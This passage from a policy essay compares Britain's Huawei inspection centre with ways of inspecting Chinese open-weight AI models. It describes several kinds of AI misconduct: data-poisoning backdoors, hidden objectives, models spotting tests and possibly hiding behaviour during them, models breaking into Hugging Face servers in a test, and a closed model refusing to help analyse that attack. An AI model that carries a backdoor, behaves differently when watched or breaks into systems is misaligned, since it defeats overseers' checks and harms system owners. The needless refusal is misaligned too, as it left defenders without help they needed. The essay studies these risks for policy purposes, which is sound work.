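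An investigator can't trace a flaw in R1's weights to a faulty line and question whoever wrote it, so evidence of intent would have to come from DeepSeek's training data and internal records, or from intelligence about the company. A customer can protect itself without knowing the cause by checking all the code the model writes, whatever the subject. The cause matters more for predicting what DeepSeek would do next, because a company that had made a mistake would have reason to correct it.

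*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) found that someone could deliberately give a model a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen phrase, by planting about 250 documents in its training data. The number needed hardly changed as the models grew larger. The response in the main experiments was harmless gibberish, so the result does not show that subtler sabotage would be as easy. But an outsider might plant a backdoor this way without the developer's knowledge, so finding one in a Chinese model would not prove that its developer was responsible.

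Auditors can find such behaviour in favourable conditions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A government inspecting a Chinese open-weight model would have the weights but usually not the training data.

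*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a method of scanning open-weight models for hidden triggers. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A tendency to write slightly worse code is harder to detect, because the flaws can take many forms. A clean scan would therefore rule out some backdoors but not all.

Testing is also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. The study did not show that models behaved better when they recognised a test, but a developer who wanted to hide a behaviour could train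 a model to suppress it whenever the situation looked like one. HCSEC's staff could have searched Huawei's source code for such instructions, whereas inspectors of an AI model have to rely mainly on making their tests resemble real use.

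## Whether the centre worked, and what an equivalent for AI would require

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which companies may not export American goods or technology without a licence. It also listed Huawei's British subsidiary. HCSEC was part of that subsidiary, so the restrictions applied to the people who inspected Huawei's equipment for the British government.

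The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the listing had hindered or delayed some of the centre's purchases of testing tools, though HCSEC still kept to its schedule in 2019. Changes to the equipment were a bigger problem, as Huawei began replacing American components with parts from other suppliers. HCSEC's early checks suggested that it would have to do more hardware analysis to be as confident in the redesigned products. The board warned that this extra work might limit how many products HCSEC could analyse, and therefore how many Britain could use.

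### From managing the risk to removing Huawei

In January 2020 the British government still intended to manage the risk. It advised operators on how to use suppliers it considered high-risk, and one condition for using Huawei was that HCSEC kept working. In May the United States tightened a rule that extends its export controls to some foreign products made with American technology. The NCSC was concerned that it and HCSEC could no longer give sufficient assurance for some Huawei products, and advised operators to stop buying them. On 14 July ministers announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Oversight Board had no input into these decisions.

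Oliver Dowden, then the digital secretary, promised that the centre would continue. According to Verdict, he told MPs that it legally belonged to Huawei to protect the company's intellectual property, and that the sanctions threatened its access to equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board called the centre's transfer to an unlisted company that November "the only option to sustain HCSEC's operation". Because the removal order covered only 5G, Huawei equipment stayed in other parts of Britain's networks, and in 2021 the NCSC still considered HCSEC essential. But the board expected operators to submit far fewer new products.

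The board's published reports stop there. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later ended the board's work and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. It is unclear whether the Banbury laboratory still inspects equipment. Soon after becoming prime minister in 2026, Andy Burnham announced that he would break up the department. In August ministers had still not confirmed where its teams would go, according to *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026).

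Huawei's British revenue fell from £1.26 billion in 2019 to £188.2 million in 2024. The company now mainly services network products still in use and sells consumer technology, according to Briefly's *Huawei counts cost of Western bans as UK business withers*.

### Does finding defects count as success?

The NCSC thought HCSEC had succeeded because it had found so many defects, and in the 2020 report called their discovery "an indication of the model working properly". On this view, inspectors should find flaws and tell the people who can act on them, and HCSEC did both. The NCSC used HCSEC's findings to tell Huawei how to repair its fixed-line equipment. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability HCSEC reported. The HCSEC Oversight Board judged that any new flaw in the old operating system would now do considerably less damage than it would have two years earlier.

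This defence is weak because almost any result would support it. The NCSC took a long list of defects as evidence that the inspectors were good, but if they had found few defects, it could have taken that as evidence that the equipment was good.

It is fairer to judge HCSEC by the objectives the board had set for it: to cover the products in use, keep the government and operators informed, improve its own technical skills, and help Huawei's developers get better at engineering and security. HCSEC did well on the first three. Its help to Huawei had much less effect. After ten years, the company was repairing individual faults, but its engineering still fell short.

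Critics can also point to the board's falling confidence. The Strategist observed in 2018 that it had fallen as HCSEC became more capable, and concluded that Australia would find the risks of using Huawei very difficult to reduce. That is a good argument against buying the equipment, but a weaker one against inspecting it. Huawei's engineering had been poor all along, so knowing less about it would have made a government more confident but no safer.

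The equipment's continued use throughout is harder to defend. HCSEC could not stop operators from buying anything. It may even have made Huawei easier to accept, since ministers made its work a condition of using the company's equipment in January 2020, after two verdicts of limited assurance. Nobody can say whether operators would have bought less without HCSEC, but BT had begun installing Huawei equipment almost four years before the centre opened.

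HCSEC's findings also cannot explain why ministers changed their minds between January and July 2020, because the defects were already public. The new factor was the American rule. A defender of the centre could reasonably answer that the NCSC's stated concern was still assurance, and that ten years of inspection had given it a basis for judging what it could no longer vouch for. But on that account, a foreign government could undermine the arrangement by changing what Huawei was able to build.

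The NCSC knew of no attack in Britain that had used the flaws HCSEC found. HCSEC deserves some of the credit, but so do the operators, whose network designs made the equipment harder for attackers to reach. No one can separate the two effects using the public record.

### Who cites Huawei in the debate about AI

People who write about Chinese AI often mention Huawei but seldom, if ever, mention HCSEC. American politicians in particular treat Huawei mainly as an example of the harm caused by acting late.

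On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The chairmen recall that a congressional committee warned about Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE in 2012, that small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They expect AI to be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

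The House chairmen say the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Their recommendations include building American alternatives, finding out which models are running where, and sharing information about threats. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in November 2026 in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

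The law professor Chinmayi Sharma is more sceptical of the comparison. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), she argues that it fails for the weights themselves, which a user can copy and keep for ever, but holds for the cloud services, chips and training programmes that Chinese companies sell alongside them. In her view, Huawei's power came from being a supplier that customers had to return to, and there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage. If she is right, inspecting a model would not address the main danger, which is dependence on the next model.

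Researchers who propose inspecting AI developers tend to cite precedents other than HCSEC. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) names the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, as the closest precedent, but adds that AI inspectors would deal more with software and computing resources than with physical materials. HCSEC is the closer match in that respect, because its staff examined a foreign company's commercial software for a government that did not trust the company.

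EU agencies have begun similar evaluations without the supplier's involvement. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that they are evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure, and cautions that models run locally still need testing, access controls and oversight.

British policy has been permissive. In December 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan, asked about open-source Chinese AI, said that the government was monitoring developments and that open models let more developers experiment and innovate (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). UK AISI tests some models, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) urges ministers to rely on the institute's expertise and not to copy any American ban.

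### Testing without the developer's consent

HCSEC depended on Huawei for funding, premises and the code it inspected. An inspector of open-weight models needs none of these from the developer. HCSEC waited 16 months for its first platform code, whereas CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release.

Taxpayers would have to pay instead. In the Just Security article *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a robust testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

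Public funding removes the conflict of interest that troubled MPs in 2013, but it creates another. The same official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. The commerce secretary also used CAISI's later DeepSeek results to promote American AI. A government laboratory therefore needs protection from its own ministers, including control over when it publishes.

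The weights are also not enough, because Chinese developers usually keep their training data private. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that testing only a model's answers seems insufficient for national security, and recommends also examining its internal workings and auditing its training data. An inspector can examine the workings of an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but auditing the data would require the developer to cooperate as Huawei did.

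Evaluators can inspect even less of a closed model. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The evaluators ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Some Chinese companies have also stopped releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba made its flagship Qwen3.7-Max available only through an online service in April 2026, as Compare the Cloud's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* notes.

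A government could make cooperation a condition of sale. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that all models, foreign or American, should have to pass safety tests before entering the American market. It concedes that China might refuse, but points out that China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to submit their models before offering them to the Chinese public. Huawei accepted inspection partly because it hoped to win customers in other countries. A company that gives away its model weights has less reason to accept inspection, unless it also wants to sell online access or hosting licences.

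### More models than inspectors

HCSEC could aim to evaluate every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 AI models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, or about 150 a year. HCSEC's highest annual total was 42 product evaluations. At that rate, it would have needed about 20 years to evaluate all 857 models.

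Inspectors could get little help from developers' published safety results. SemiAnalysis found such results for only 31 of 857 releases by Chinese AI firms, and for only 9 at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

The problem is somewhat smaller than the total suggests, because automated tests are quicker than a study of Huawei's code and no government needs to test every model. HCSEC ranked products by risk, and an AI testing laboratory could start with the models that hospitals, banks and government departments use. But it would first have to know which models those are. HCSEC learned which products were in use from a handful of telecoms operators, who helped to plan its work. AI has no equivalent group of customers, which is a good reason to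 adopt the House chairmen's recommendation on finding out which models are in use.

### Nobody to order a repair from

The NCSC could demand that Huawei rewrite dangerous code. Huawei had engineers to do the work, and it had contracts and a British business to protect. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no obligation to fix it for the people who download it. Even if the developer releases a corrected version, the flawed copies keep working, and neither the developer nor a government can update them remotely.

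Users can sometimes make the repair themselves. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. When researchers put the same question to a model derived from it, that model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". However, censorship is relatively easy to notice, and users cannot deliberately correct a flaw they have not found. The freedom to modify a model also lets criminals remove its safeguards, which the House chairmen say costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

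The companies that host Chinese models for others could take over part of the supplier's role, because they have customers and contracts and can withdraw a model from their own service. At present they promise little. The former official writing for Just Security notes that Microsoft, in its documentation, describes the models it does not sell directly as not "evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves customers to assess the risk.

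*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) offers a framework that could help. A supplier and a government customer would compile the evidence about a system together, and contracts would oblige the supplier to be open about it. If there were no relationship with the supplier, the security body would have to gather all the evidence itself. A government using a downloaded Chinese model would often be in this position, and it would be unclear who would repair any defects.

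### Removing a file that anyone can copy

Britain gave its operators more than seven years to remove Huawei from 5G, even though telecoms equipment is expensive, bulky and in the hands of a few companies. Model weights are files, and a ban cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Sharma doubts that an American ban on downloading would even be lawful. The restrictions Congress has enacted work through the government's own purchases. One law, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

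Even a government that controls its own purchases may not know which AI models it is buying. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the American company Cisco showing that a model's country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models it was built on. A department that bans Chinese AI could therefore still use a product based on a Chinese model.

### Bans, isolation and domestic models

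A government can ban a product without finding a defect in it. In 2024 the US Commerce Department prohibited antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the country's intelligence services. A ban therefore avoids a problem HCSEC never solved, that inspectors cannot prove the absence of sabotage. It makes most sense where even a small chance of sabotage is unacceptable, such as in weapons or the control of a power grid.

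Elsewhere a ban can do more harm than good. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model refused because its safeguards treated the request as hacking. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines. A ban on Chinese models would not have prevented the attack, but it would have removed the tool that worked. Chatham House adds that a British ban would most hurt firms that cannot afford the largest American laboratories' fees.

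Isolation means running the weights on machines that the user controls, as the EU agencies are doing. No data then has to go to China, and the developer cannot quietly change the model. But the model's flaws remain, so it may still write insecure code or be hijacked. The user can reduce the damage by limiting which files and systems the model can reach. Britain took similar precautions with Huawei, and they would help whether a flaw was accidental or deliberate. They are probably the part of the British approach most worth copying, because they also protect against defects that inspectors miss.

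Domestic models would reduce dependence on China, and they come first in the House chairmen's recommendations. The chairmen also find that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete at the price and performance the market demands. Building one would take time, and the new model would need testing too. Britain applied the same reasoning in its telecoms security law, and the NCSC expected the law's new duties to improve every supplier's equipment, including Huawei's.
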